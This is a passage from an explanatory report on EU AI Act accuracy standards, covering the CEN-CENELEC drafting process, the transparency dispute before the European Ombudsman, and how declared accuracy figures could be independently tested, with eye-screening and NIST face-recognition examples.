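The current request, dated 23 June 2025, replaced the 2023 version because the Act's final text had changed and the standards bodies had reported long delays. The European Commission set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later, which the accuracy standard missed. The request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace it.

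Annex II of the request sets conditions for all the standards, including these:

- Where applicable, a standard must contain testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria" for compliance.
- It must show which of its clauses cover which requirements of the Act, and which requirements it leaves out. This goes in an annex called Annex Z.
- A clause that only sends the reader to another standard can't claim to cover the legal requirements dealt with there.
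- International standards can serve as a basis only if they are compatible with the Act's definitions and aims.

The rule on references limits how much the accuracy standard can leave to other standards. If a clause only required makers of image-reading tools to follow a separate computer vision standard, it would give them no presumption of conformity unless the Commission approved the vision standard too.

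For eight of the ten areas in its request, the Commission wants specifications that "comprehensively cover" the relevant part of the Act. For accuracy, it instead asks for specifications that support Article 15(3), the duty to declare metrics and levels. It also says they must ensure an appropriate level of accuracy, which is the broader duty in Article 15(1). A standard that covered only how to declare figures would not meet this broader requirement.

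Providers must also "validate the effectiveness" of their metrics and levels. For a mole checker, that seems to require evidence both that it finds 95% of melanomas and that 95% is enough to keep the risk to patients acceptable.

Before approving a standard, the European Commission will assess it against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. According to the Commission's reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman in February 2026, a standard must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible. Its requirements should also concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. A clause requiring the provider to employ a qualified statistician would therefore be a poor fit.

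### From Part 2 to Part 4

The drafting takes place in Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021. The committee first combined accuracy with robustness in prEN 18229-2, the second part of a planned "AI trustworthiness framework". (The letters "pr" mark a draft European standard.)

In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the draft standards for the AI Act. They found problems with the drafts' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. That October, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, which they announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

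For a while the accuracy draft moved quickly. The trade union confederation ETUC reported in its newsletter on the committee's work that a revised version circulated in December 2025 and that the working group dealt with the remaining objections on 28 and 30 January. The group planned to send its final version to the Commission around the end of February. The next stage would have been the public enquiry, when anyone can comment through a national standards body.

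Instead, the project was reorganised. In February, a single part of the framework had covered logging, transparency and human oversight. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July list of major standards from the Luxembourg government, shows a separate part for each of these subjects and doesn't mention accuracy. The German standards body's project page, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date of a new Part 4, which covers only accuracy.

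The most likely reason for the split is that the Commission's request treats accuracy and robustness as separate areas, and its officials had already criticised the drafts' structure. A draft that was nearly ready for public comment in February was a "planned document" in August, although the committee may have kept much of the old text despite the new project number.

The abstract on StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes a document with "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance for accuracy of AI systems" that is "not specific to any particular sector". The document therefore probably won't set a minimum score for any one use.

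### The standard that was finished first

The first standard to complete the process, EN 18286, sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July.

| | Quality management | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Draft ready for public enquiry | Working group draft |
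| January 2026 | Enquiry closes and the draft fails to get enough votes | Working group deals with remaining objections |
| February to March 2026 | Five-day meeting to deal with comments | Draft due to go to the Commission |
| July to August 2026 | Published | Restarted as Part 4 |
| October 2026 | Cited in the Official Journal | Still in development |

The citation gives the standard its legal effect. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates this to 14 October 2026, under Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

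Even this standard was hard to agree on, although its requirements are of the kind that different industries can most easily share. A bank and a scanner manufacturer, for example, can keep test records in much the same way. The enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), drew 1,288 comments. In the vote, it fell short on both the number of national members in favour and their share of the population.

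A good management system doesn't guarantee that a product is accurate. A provider could follow EN 18286 carefully, document every test, and still sell a mole checker that misses a third of melanomas. The presumption of conformity would cover the provider's procedures but not the product's error rate.

The quality standard took a year to get from its enquiry draft to the Official Journal. If the accuracy standard takes as long, it will have to enter its enquiry almost immediately to be cited by 2 December 2027, when Article 15 starts to apply to hiring, credit and other Annex III systems. The exceptional measures may save some time, but another failed vote could easily cancel that saving. Providers also need time to read a standard and run the tests it requires, so a citation in late November 2027 would be of little use to them that year.

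### A procedure or a number

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, anticipated the main difficulty, which is that standards may be unable to prescribe metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system or fully define how to measure accuracy. The brief calls instead for general requirements to ensure that the metrics and thresholds providers choose are "demonstrably appropriate and effective".

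But it also warns that a document containing only guidance can't give a presumption of conformity, and that a long list of abstract requirements would do more harm than good.

How much a procedure achieves depends on how it is written, as these invented clauses show:

| Clause | What an assessor can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "The provider must choose suitable metrics and explain its choice." | Whether there is an explanation | Whether the explanation is any good |
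| "The provider must fix the measure and acceptance threshold in writing before the test. On cases not used in development, the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval must reach the threshold." | The dates, the origin of the cases and the arithmetic | Where the threshold should be |
| "A tool that decides which patients see a dermatologist must find at least 98% of melanomas." | Whether the tool reaches 98% in a test | Which patients and reference labels to use, and whether 98% is the right figure |

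The clause about fixing the threshold in advance sets no minimum score, but two assessors could apply it and reach the same answer. It would work for both a mole checker and a credit model, and would prevent a provider from lowering its target after seeing the results or passing with a tiny sample. So the Commission's demand for objectively verifiable criteria doesn't require a minimum score for each use.

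It doesn't stop a provider from choosing a threshold of 60%, though. It would also do little for recruitment software, because a provider could follow it perfectly while using past hiring decisions as the right answers.

The committee could limit the choice of threshold by tying it to something outside the provider's control. For example, a system might have to perform at most three percentage points worse than the procedure it replaces on the same cases. The threshold would then vary by use. If dermatologists find 88% of melanomas, the tool would have to find at least 85%, and if caseworkers spot 70% of the benefit applications that contain serious errors, software would have to spot at least 67%.

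This seems the most promising approach for a standard that covers every sector, but the committee would have to agree on the margin and on limits for false alarms. The rule also fails where no procedure exists or the existing one is too poor to be worth matching.

Another danger of a procedural standard is that, once the Commission cites it, a provider that has followed every step may be presumed to have achieved appropriate accuracy, however low a threshold it chose.

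The committee could avoid this problem by using Annex Z to claim that its procedure covers the duty to measure and declare accuracy, and to state that it doesn't settle whether a given level is appropriate. The Commission's request allows partial coverage, although a standard that left out the level would not fully meet the accuracy section. An incomplete standard that disclosed the gap would be better than one that accepted any documented threshold as sufficient.

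### Standards for particular kinds of system

The Commission's request allows more specific rules, or "vertical specifications", for particular sectors and mentions the biometric systems in Annex III as possible subjects. Of the sections on the ten areas, only the one on accuracy calls for metrics and levels specific to certain systems, "where justified".

Several related documents are in progress, and together they touch on most parts of an accuracy specification:

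| Part of the specification | Related document |
|---|---|
| Task | prEN 18288, a classification of computer vision tasks |
| Measure | ISO/IEC 4213, on measuring performance; prEN 18281, on evaluating computer vision; ISO/IEC 23282, on evaluating language systems |
| Reference labels and test data | prEN 18284, on the quality of datasets |
| Results for different groups | prEN 18283, on bias |
| Acceptance threshold | prEN 18228, on risk management, in general terms |
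| Way of checking | prEN 18285, on conformity assessment |

ISO/IEC 4213 is an international project on measuring performance in classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks. Classification includes sorting moles into harmless and suspicious ones, while regression means predicting a quantity, such as how much of a loan a borrower will repay. Common definitions would help buyers because two providers could no longer define the same measure differently, but the definitions wouldn't set limits on errors, such as how many melanomas a system may miss.

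ISO/IEC 4213 would also have to fit the Act's aims before it could support a presumption of conformity. The Commission has already rejected ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, for this purpose. That standard's concept of risk differs from the Act's, so the committee wrote EN 18286 instead. According to the JRC, international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act protects the people affected by it. For example, a bank might regard wrongly rejecting a mortgage applicant as a small loss of business, but the applicant may lose the chance to buy a home.

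The draft standard prEN 18281 covers methods for evaluating computer vision systems. The JRC expects it to provide specific requirements and guidance for some applications. But the draft groups systems by technology, while the acceptable error rate depends on how a system is used. A skin mole checker, a border camera and software that inspects lifts for worn cables could all fall within its scope. Evaluators may be able to count errors the same way for all three, but the errors would cause different kinds of harm.

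The bias draft, prEN 18283, comes closer to a value judgement. According to ETUC, it defines concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias that the provider or deployer didn't intend. It covers bias both in the data and from design choices. For the accuracy standard, the important question is which gap between groups a provider must measure. Amsterdam equalised the share of all applicants in each group that it wrongly flagged, but a different measure would have shown a much larger gap. If the committee only lists the possible measures, providers can still choose the most flattering one.

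The risk management draft, prEN 18228, describes methods for deciding whether a provider's measures reduce risk to an acceptable level. This is the closest any of these documents comes to setting the acceptance threshold. But the draft applies to a broad range of products, so it is unlikely to set that level for any one of them.

A standard for a single use could supply the missing figures, but a general AI committee such as JTC 21 is poorly suited to writing it. The figure for a melanoma tool depends on how reliably pathologists diagnose early melanomas, how quickly a missed one spreads and how many biopsies a health service can do. Setting a figure for exam scoring requires different expertise. JTC 21 had 195 participants in spring 2025 and 35 documents in progress by the following summer. It would need to recruit new specialists for every use, then get national members from across Europe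 to agree on how many mistakes are tolerable.

### Why standards bodies avoid value judgements

More expertise may not be enough. In *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default* (2024), the Oxford technology regulation researchers Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that standards bodies could answer hard moral questions themselves, but would lack the democratic legitimacy to do so. Technical committees tend to exclude the public and people without specialist knowledge. The bodies have therefore preferred to follow an existing consensus. Where there is none, developers and users have to decide.

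A committee writing the accuracy standard can require providers to test on data they haven't used in training, because there is a consensus that they should, but there is none on how many needless biopsies are worth one early diagnosis. A clause requiring an "appropriate" balance would get through a vote more easily than a specific ratio, and each provider would then choose its own balance.

Laux and his co-authors propose that standards instead require "ethical disclosure by default", with minimum rules for testing, documentation and public reporting. People closer to each use could then make the moral choices with better information. For instance, the maker of a mole checker might have to publish the checker's true and false positives and negatives at several decision thresholds. A hospital could work out how many patients it would send for a biopsy at each threshold, and choose a threshold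 on that basis.

Disclosure is a good remedy when the person who reads the figures can act on them and cares about the people affected. A hospital, for example, has statisticians and a duty to its patients. But an employer may be content with software that rejects many good applicants, as long as it finds enough people to fill its vacancies. These errors harm the rejected applicants, who have no say in the threshold. For such uses, disclosure would help regulators and journalists but wouldn't replace a minimum accuracy requirement.

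The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, has proposed a benchmarking institute. A permanent body could pay for specialist panels and hidden test cases, which a drafting committee can't easily do. It could also show the effects of each possible threshold, such as how many existing tools would fail at 90% and how many melanomas the rest would miss. A politically accountable body would still have to choose the threshold, but it would know the consequences of each option.

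### The dispute over secrecy

If a standard contains value judgements, it matters who made them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about how JTC 21 works. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the clients of any consultants, and the committee's minutes and working documents. It also argued that large technology companies dominate the committee's work.

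The European Commission (2025) had already turned down a similar request in a letter to the group, citing data protection and copyright. It suggested that interested people could ask to take part through their national standards body. This would demand a lot of a patients' group that only wants to know who argued for a particular clause.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission also argued that this applies only once it has cited a standard in the Official Journal. Until then, it said, releasing drafts and minutes would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell the finished standards.

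It also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, because a ban on conflicts of interest would keep AI companies out and deprive the committee of their technical knowledge. That is a fair objection to a ban, but a committee can publish the names of its members' employers without excluding anyone.

CEN and CENELEC answered separately in an annex to the Commission's reply. Their internal rules restrict working documents to participating organisations, but they said any interested party can see and comment on a draft during the public enquiry. They also said they had made unusual efforts to inform people about the AI standards, including through a website, a LinkedIn group and the ETUC newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers.

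Industry's influence is hard to establish. The Commission says a survey showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the committee's experts. But only 146 of the 195 eligible people answered, and ETUC cautions that they may not be representative. If 74 respondents, just over half, belonged to these groups and none of the 49 non-respondents did, the groups' share would be 38%. "Independents" could also include consultants who work for technology companies.

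The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, wasn't fully satisfied with the Commission's answers. In her letter of 30 April 2026 (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026), she noted that the Court had not decided whether the public should also have access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about the Commission's legal means of demanding more openness.

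On 25 November, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration, according to her office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). The Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make the bodies more transparent, and made several suggestions. Her office's announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), presents this as a request to the Commission. The request isn't binding, and the standards bodies can keep their rules for now.

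Those rules may also change through a new law on European standardisation, which the Commission has proposed to replace the one from 2012 (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). Lawmakers could use it to require the publication of minutes and affiliations.

The case for doing so is strong for accuracy, because important choices can look like technical details, such as whether a tool's measured score or the lower end of its confidence interval must reach the threshold. At the enquiry, readers would see which rule the committee had chosen, but they couldn't tell whether the proposal came from a statistician or from a company whose product would fail under the other rule.

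With more openness, experts may speak less frankly because their employers can read what they said, and companies may share less about how their products fail. Publishing affiliations and the reasons for each major decision, without attributing every remark, would avoid most of these problems.

### What the Commission can do itself

Article 41 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, allows the Commission to write common specifications itself if, for example, the committee's standards are late or don't meet the request, and no suitable standard is expected within a reasonable time. A provider that follows these specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard. The Commission has used a similar power to set figures for HIV tests.

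In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to use this power for the AI Act. It said it valued the way standards reflect technical progress and agreement among industry and society, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It has limited influence on the drafts. Its officials attend JTC 21's meetings as observers without a vote, and it can reject a finished standard but cannot rewrite its technical content.

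Common specifications for accuracy in general would have the same problem as the committee's draft, because the Commission can't name one figure for every use either. They make more sense for a few narrow uses with reliable labels, such as searching for a face in a database of a given size. The Commission would need outside specialists, since the officials who review the standards know AI and standardisation but not every field where people use AI.

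The Commission has also said it could issue guidance to fill the gaps left by the delay. Guidance would be quicker to write, but it wouldn't give a presumption of conformity.

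## Checking and comparing declared figures

Even with a finished standard, someone has to check that a provider's accuracy figure is true. Suppose the maker of a recruitment tool declares that the tool picks out 90% of suitable applicants. The company puts the figure in the instructions for use and the test report in its technical documentation. It can then sign a declaration that the tool complies with the AI Act and start selling it without any outsider having looked at the test.

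Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, providers of most Annex III systems must upload their instructions for use, which state the system's accuracy, to a public EU database. Rivals and journalists could then see a claim of 90% accuracy, but not the test report behind it.

### Who checks before the sale

Article 43 sets out the conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. As Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025) explain in *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, the procedure depends on the type of system:

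| System | Who carries out the check |
|---|---|
| Recruitment, exam, credit, welfare and court tools | The provider |
| Remote face recognition and other biometric systems in Annex III | The provider or a notified body, if harmonised standards are available |
| Medical devices and other regulated products | Usually a notified body, under the product's own law |

If a biometrics provider has no harmonised standard to follow, it must have a notified body check its system. The delay to the accuracy standard therefore means more outside checking for face recognition, but not for recruitment software. When the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a market surveillance authority, the national body that oversees products already on sale, does the check instead.

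A notified body starts with the provider's documents. It can ask for the test data and further tests. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it has to run its own.

Berendt and colleagues want outside audits for all high-risk systems, and note that the Commission can extend them to the other Annex III uses without a new law. They cite a welfare fraud system in Rotterdam and Workday's software for screening job applicants. In both cases, outsiders raised concerns after internal checks had disclosed nothing. The Workday case is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the US court only allowed an age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action. Two of the paper's nine authors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a company that tests and certifies technology. Still, a recruitment company has an interest in passing its own product, and rejected applicants can't see the test.

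### What an authority can demand afterwards

Article 74 of the adopted Act lets a market surveillance authority demand the documentation and the training, validation and test data. The authority can get the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has found tests based on the data and documentation insufficient. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that breaches of the high-risk requirements can lead to fines of up to €15 million; for a large company, the limit is 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

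To repeat the provider's test, the authority needs four things:

| Needed | Why |
|---|---|
| The test cases in their original form | A cropped or compressed photograph can change the tool's answer |
| The reference labels | Another panel would label some cases differently |
| The exact software version and decision threshold | Changing either can change the error rates |
| The scoring code | Rules for unreadable images or repeat visits can move the result by several points |

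The authority may find that some of the test data no longer exists. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, but that rule doesn't mention the test data, and a hospital may have lent its patients' images for a shorter period.

If the authority has all four and gets the same figure, it knows that the provider reported its test correctly, but not whether the test was any good. A mole checker tested on the same patients it was trained on would get the same inflated score again. To find out how well the tool works, the authority has to run it on new cases.

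### Seven eye-screening systems on the same patients

*Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) compared commercial software that looks for diabetic eye disease. The study used 311,604 images from 23,724 US veterans screened at clinics in Seattle and Atlanta between 2006 and 2018. No participating company had used the images to develop its software.

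The researchers invited 23 companies, and five took part with seven systems. Each company sent its software, locked against changes, on a computer that stayed offline during the test. Beforehand, the companies could ask for details of the cameras and image format and adjust their software. All seven systems had regulatory approval or were already in clinical use.

Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and specificity from 60% to 84% when measured against the clinics' original grades. The least sensitive product therefore missed about half of the patients who needed a referral, and the most sensitive missed about one in seven.

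The original grades were imperfect, so eye specialists regraded 735 of the visits without seeing the original grades. Measured against the specialists' grades, the clinics' own graders had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 84%. Only one system, G, was not significantly worse than the clinics' graders on either measure. Two others found 93% of the cases but raised more false alarms.

The task was also unusually strict, because the veterans' clinics refer patients with any sign of the disease, while many health services refer only moderate or worse cases. On moderate or worse cases, three of the seven systems did about as well as the human graders. But system A missed 26% of the most advanced cases, which can cause severe vision loss. The published percentage and p-value imply 11 misses in 43 cases, so the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 40%, and even 15% would be alarming.

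The paper also illustrates why an authority would want the scoring code. It gives a 95% interval of 80.8% to 83.6% for the human graders' sensitivity. That range extends only one standard error each way, instead of about two, and the standard error is calculated from all 735 visits. Sensitivity depends only on the visits that needed a referral, and the percentages imply that there were 343. The interval should run from about 78% to 86%. The researchers compared the systems with a separate exact test, so the incorrect interval doesn't undermine their comparisons.

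A hospital can't use the results to avoid system A, because the researchers agreed to keep company names secret to encourage the companies to take part.

### A larger test with the names published

In *Comparison of 21 artificial intelligence algorithms in automated diabetic retinopathy screening*, Kubin, Huhtinen and colleagues (2024) tested more systems on far fewer people, using photographs of 156 patients taken with a handheld camera. The camera's maker, Optomed, employed at least one of the authors. With so few patients, chance could easily change the ranking of systems that perform similarly.

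The most informative test since 2021 comes from England's eye-screening programme. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025) ran eight systems on about 1.2 million images from North East London and published the results for each named system in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*. The table covers 201,438 screening visits. "Referable" disease is serious enough for the programme to refer the patient to a hospital.

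| System | Referable disease found | False-alarm rate | Visits left for human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 69.5% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 39.8% | 48.5% |
| EyeCheckup AI | 95.8% | 60.1% | 64.9% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 25.5% | 34.1% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 44.0% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 19.1% | 28.3% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 13.5% | 22.8% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 24.6% | 32.7% |

Some of these comparisons require no value judgement. EyeArt found more disease than EyeCheckup AI and raised fewer false alarms. OphtAI also did better than DRISTi on both measures, but DRISTi found more of the most advanced cases (98.7%, against 95.8% for OphtAI). Choosing between NEC and MONA means weighing missed disease against human graders' workload. MONA would leave graders about 102,000 fewer visits than NEC would, but it would miss about 3,500 more referable cases, most of them at an early stage.

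EyeArt's maker has reported a specificity of 88%, but in this study it was about 60%. Much of the gap probably comes from the definition of a false alarm. EyeArt flagged 84.5% of patients whose disease was too mild for the English programme to refer, and all of these counted as false alarms. Among patients with no disease, its specificity was about 74%. Even so, a buyer who relied on the 88% figure would have hired too few graders.

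The results also depend on the scoring rules. The sensitivities in the table exclude visits whose images the human graders couldn't read. If those visits count as cases the software should flag, MONA's sensitivity falls from 84.2% to 75.2%. The false-alarm rates may be somewhat too high, because the programme rechecks only 10% of the visits that a first grader considers free of disease. If the software flags disease that the first grader missed, that will usually count as a false alarm.

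Rudnicka and colleagues had invited 25 companies and given them 15 months to submit their software. Eight did, a larger share than in the anonymous American test, so publishing names doesn't necessarily deter companies from taking part. But Google and the maker of IDx-DR were invited to both tests and completed neither. Companies that expect to do badly have reason to stay out, so the products that weren't submitted may be worse than those in the table.

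### How NIST tests face recognition

For face recognition, the US standards agency NIST has made this kind of comparison permanent. Its rules are in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, by Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019). A test works like this:

1. The developer sends NIST finished software, without having to explain how it works.
2. NIST checks that the software gives the same outputs on its computers as on the developer's.
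3. NIST runs it on photographs that developers never see. If the software tries to contact a server, NIST stops the developer's tests and deletes all its reports.
4. NIST sets the decision threshold so that a fixed share of pairs showing different people match, and measures how many pairs showing the same person the software misses.
5. NIST publishes the result next to everyone else's.

In 2019 NIST tested searches on a main set of 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people from its sequestered collection. The false match rate is fixed, as in the EU's border rules, so the miss rates of different systems can be compared.

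The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives figures as of 30 March 2026. When NIST allowed one false match in a million, the best system for comparing mugshots missed one genuine pair in 500. The same system missed about one in 30 when comparing visa photographs with pictures from a kiosk.

Rankings also depend on the type of photograph. In March 2026 an algorithm from the company ROC came fourth on mugshots but 14th on a test with faces turned far to one side, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. A buyer should therefore compare algorithms on the test closest to its own use instead of looking up the overall leader.

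Developers have a strong reason to take part in NIST's voluntary tests. Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* explains that many public and private customers expect a NIST result or require one in their contracts. The eye-screening researchers had no similar customer demand to help them persuade developers to take part.

### What a NIST score leaves out

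Most of NIST's photographs are much better than those from a street camera. The Federation of American Scientists describes the case of Christopher Gatlin, whom US police arrested after software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. He spent 17 months in jail for an assault he didn't commit. A miss rate of one in 500 on mugshots is almost useless for predicting how accurate a search like that will be, and there is no large collection of such pictures with known identities to test on.

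The averages can also hide large differences between groups. For the top system in March 2025, the false match rate was about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 50 for West African women over 65. Rates for such narrow groups are uncertain, and some mislabelled photographs may inflate them. But *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the gaps persisted in the September 2026 results.

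NIST tests an algorithm, but a police force buys a product and chooses its settings. The American Civil Liberties Union found that Amazon's software matched 28 members of Congress to other people's mugshots. Amazon replied that the group had used the default confidence threshold of 80%, while Amazon's documentation recommended 99% for law enforcement. A test at a fixed false match rate wouldn't show that customers might leave the default unchanged.

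The test also becomes less useful for comparing algorithms over time. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening* that the leading algorithms' results on the test's mature benchmarks were converging in August 2026. NIST can add harder photographs, but it may not rerun a developer's older algorithms on them, even if customers still use those versions.

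Testing also requires money for computers and staff. In 2025 NIST paused its face and iris tests to upgrade its systems (Biometric Update, *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*). According to Singal's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (2026), since October 2026 newcomers have had to reach a minimum accuracy at comparing two faces before NIST will test them on searching a database. That should save NIST from running long searches with software that has little chance of doing well.

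### The comparison with a water meter

Recital 74, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, mentions the EU's directives on weighing and measuring instruments, which aim to make trade fair. For example, a household cold-water meter may be wrong by at most 2% at normal flow rates and 5% at very low ones. An outside body examines the design before the meter is sold. To test a meter, a laboratory runs a known volume of water through it. The laboratory has checked its equipment against a better reference, which was itself checked against a national standard.

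AI testing can copy some of this:

| Part of the scheme | Can AI testing copy it? |
|---|---|
| Outside test of the design | Yes, and more easily, because copies of the same software are identical |
| Stated operating conditions | Yes, such as the camera, the patients and the threshold |
| Seal against tampering | Yes, by locking the software version |
| Checks during use | Yes, but with new cases from each place of use |
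| Reference much more accurate than the device | Only for some tasks |
| Limit on the error of each measurement | Rarely, since most systems sort cases into classes |

Finding an accurate enough reference is a serious obstacle to checking declared figures. Metrologists generally want the reference's uncertainty to be no more than about a third of the error they are checking for. A laboratory can achieve that when measuring water, but in the German melanoma study, the expert panel disagreed with 15% of the hospitals' diagnoses, so those diagnoses couldn't be used to check whether a tool has a 5% error rate.

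A meter also behaves predictably between the flow rates the laboratory tests, so one that is accurate at 100 and 200 litres an hour will almost certainly be accurate at 150. A mole checker, by contrast, can be right about two photographs and wrong about a third that looks much like both. An assessor can therefore put a limit on the share of errors in a population but can't promise a particular patient that the answer is within 2% of the truth.

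The water-meter rules also forbid exploiting the permitted error or systematically favouring one side, so a manufacturer can't make every meter read 1.9% high. An accuracy specification could similarly forbid a credit provider from using its whole error allowance to reject reliable borrowers.

### Tuning to the test

A provider whose sales depend on a test will try to do well on it, sometimes without improving the product. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars could detect an emissions test and pollute less during the test.

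Keeping the test cases secret prevents a developer from training on them, but the developer can still learn from its scores. Grother and colleagues explain that NIST accepts one submission every four months from each developer, partly to slow this down. At that rate, trying 20 versions takes more than six years. The size of the collection also helps, because chance can raise a version's score very little on a million pairs of photographs. Chance has a larger effect on a secret set of 100 melanomas, so that set would need a much stricter limit on submissions.

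Developers can still train for the type of photograph they expect in the test. That is useful if customers have similar photographs, but otherwise it makes the test result misleading. A provider could also submit a better version than the one it sells. To check for this, authorities may acquire products under a cover identity, which EU market surveillance law allows. An authority could take out an ordinary subscription to a recruitment tool and test the version customers get.

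### Contesting a secret test

A provider that fails a secret test can reasonably object that it can't check the test for errors. Suppose a tool must find 98% of melanomas, but 3% of the cases labelled melanoma in the test are really harmless moles. A tool that classified every case correctly would score 97% and fail, and its maker couldn't prove that the labels were wrong. EU law also requires authorities to state the exact grounds for a decision against a product, and the AI Act requires an appeal procedure against notified bodies' decisions. A failing score on cases the provider can't see may not be sufficient grounds.

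But if the test body reveals the cases, it can't safely use them again. If it reveals only the tool's errors and then removes those cases, the test becomes easier for every tool. A tool that missed 50 of 1,000 melanomas would then score 100% on the remaining 950.

A better solution is to let independent experts, bound to secrecy, review the disputed cases, plus a random sample of the others to catch labels that wrongly favour the tool. The test body could also publish its labelling rules and some example cases, and regularly replace whole random batches of test cases. NIST already settles one kind of dispute before the test begins by checking that the software runs correctly.

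This would cost more than an ordinary secret test, but a provider could lose its market because of the result. For a research comparison that only informs buyers, publishing the method and a sample of cases is probably enough.

### Who could run such tests in Europe

International standards bodies are considering common rules for assessors. ETUC reported in February 2026 that a proposed standard, ISO/IEC 26582, was open for voting until 29 April. It covers how to assess an AI system's "functional correctness", which is close to what the AI Act means by accuracy, and would build on ISO/IEC 25059, an existing quality model for AI systems. A related draft, ISO/IEC 42107, gives general guidance on setting up assessment schemes.

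New international standards usually take two to three years to develop, so ISO/IEC 26582 is unlikely to be ready when Article 15 starts to apply in December 2027. The standard could make different assessors' work more consistent with each other, but they would still need test cases.

Since 2023, the EU has co-funded four Testing and Experimentation Facilities, for health, manufacturing, farming and cities. They help companies test products before sale, so they have useful equipment and expertise. But because they work for those companies, they are a poor choice for holding secret test cases unless they keep that role separate from their work for companies.

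Testing on sequestered data would fit better under Article 84 of the Act, which requires the Commission to designate "Union AI testing support structures". These can test products for market surveillance authorities and give them independent advice. Such a body could keep sequestered images for eye screening or face searches and run each new version of a system on them, as NIST does.

It would also need a way to get companies to take part. An authority can investigate a product it suspects, but a useful comparison has to include most of the products on the market. Public buyers could help by requiring a result from the shared test in their contracts. If Europe's health services did so for eye screening, companies that stay out of voluntary comparisons would have to take part or lose those contracts.
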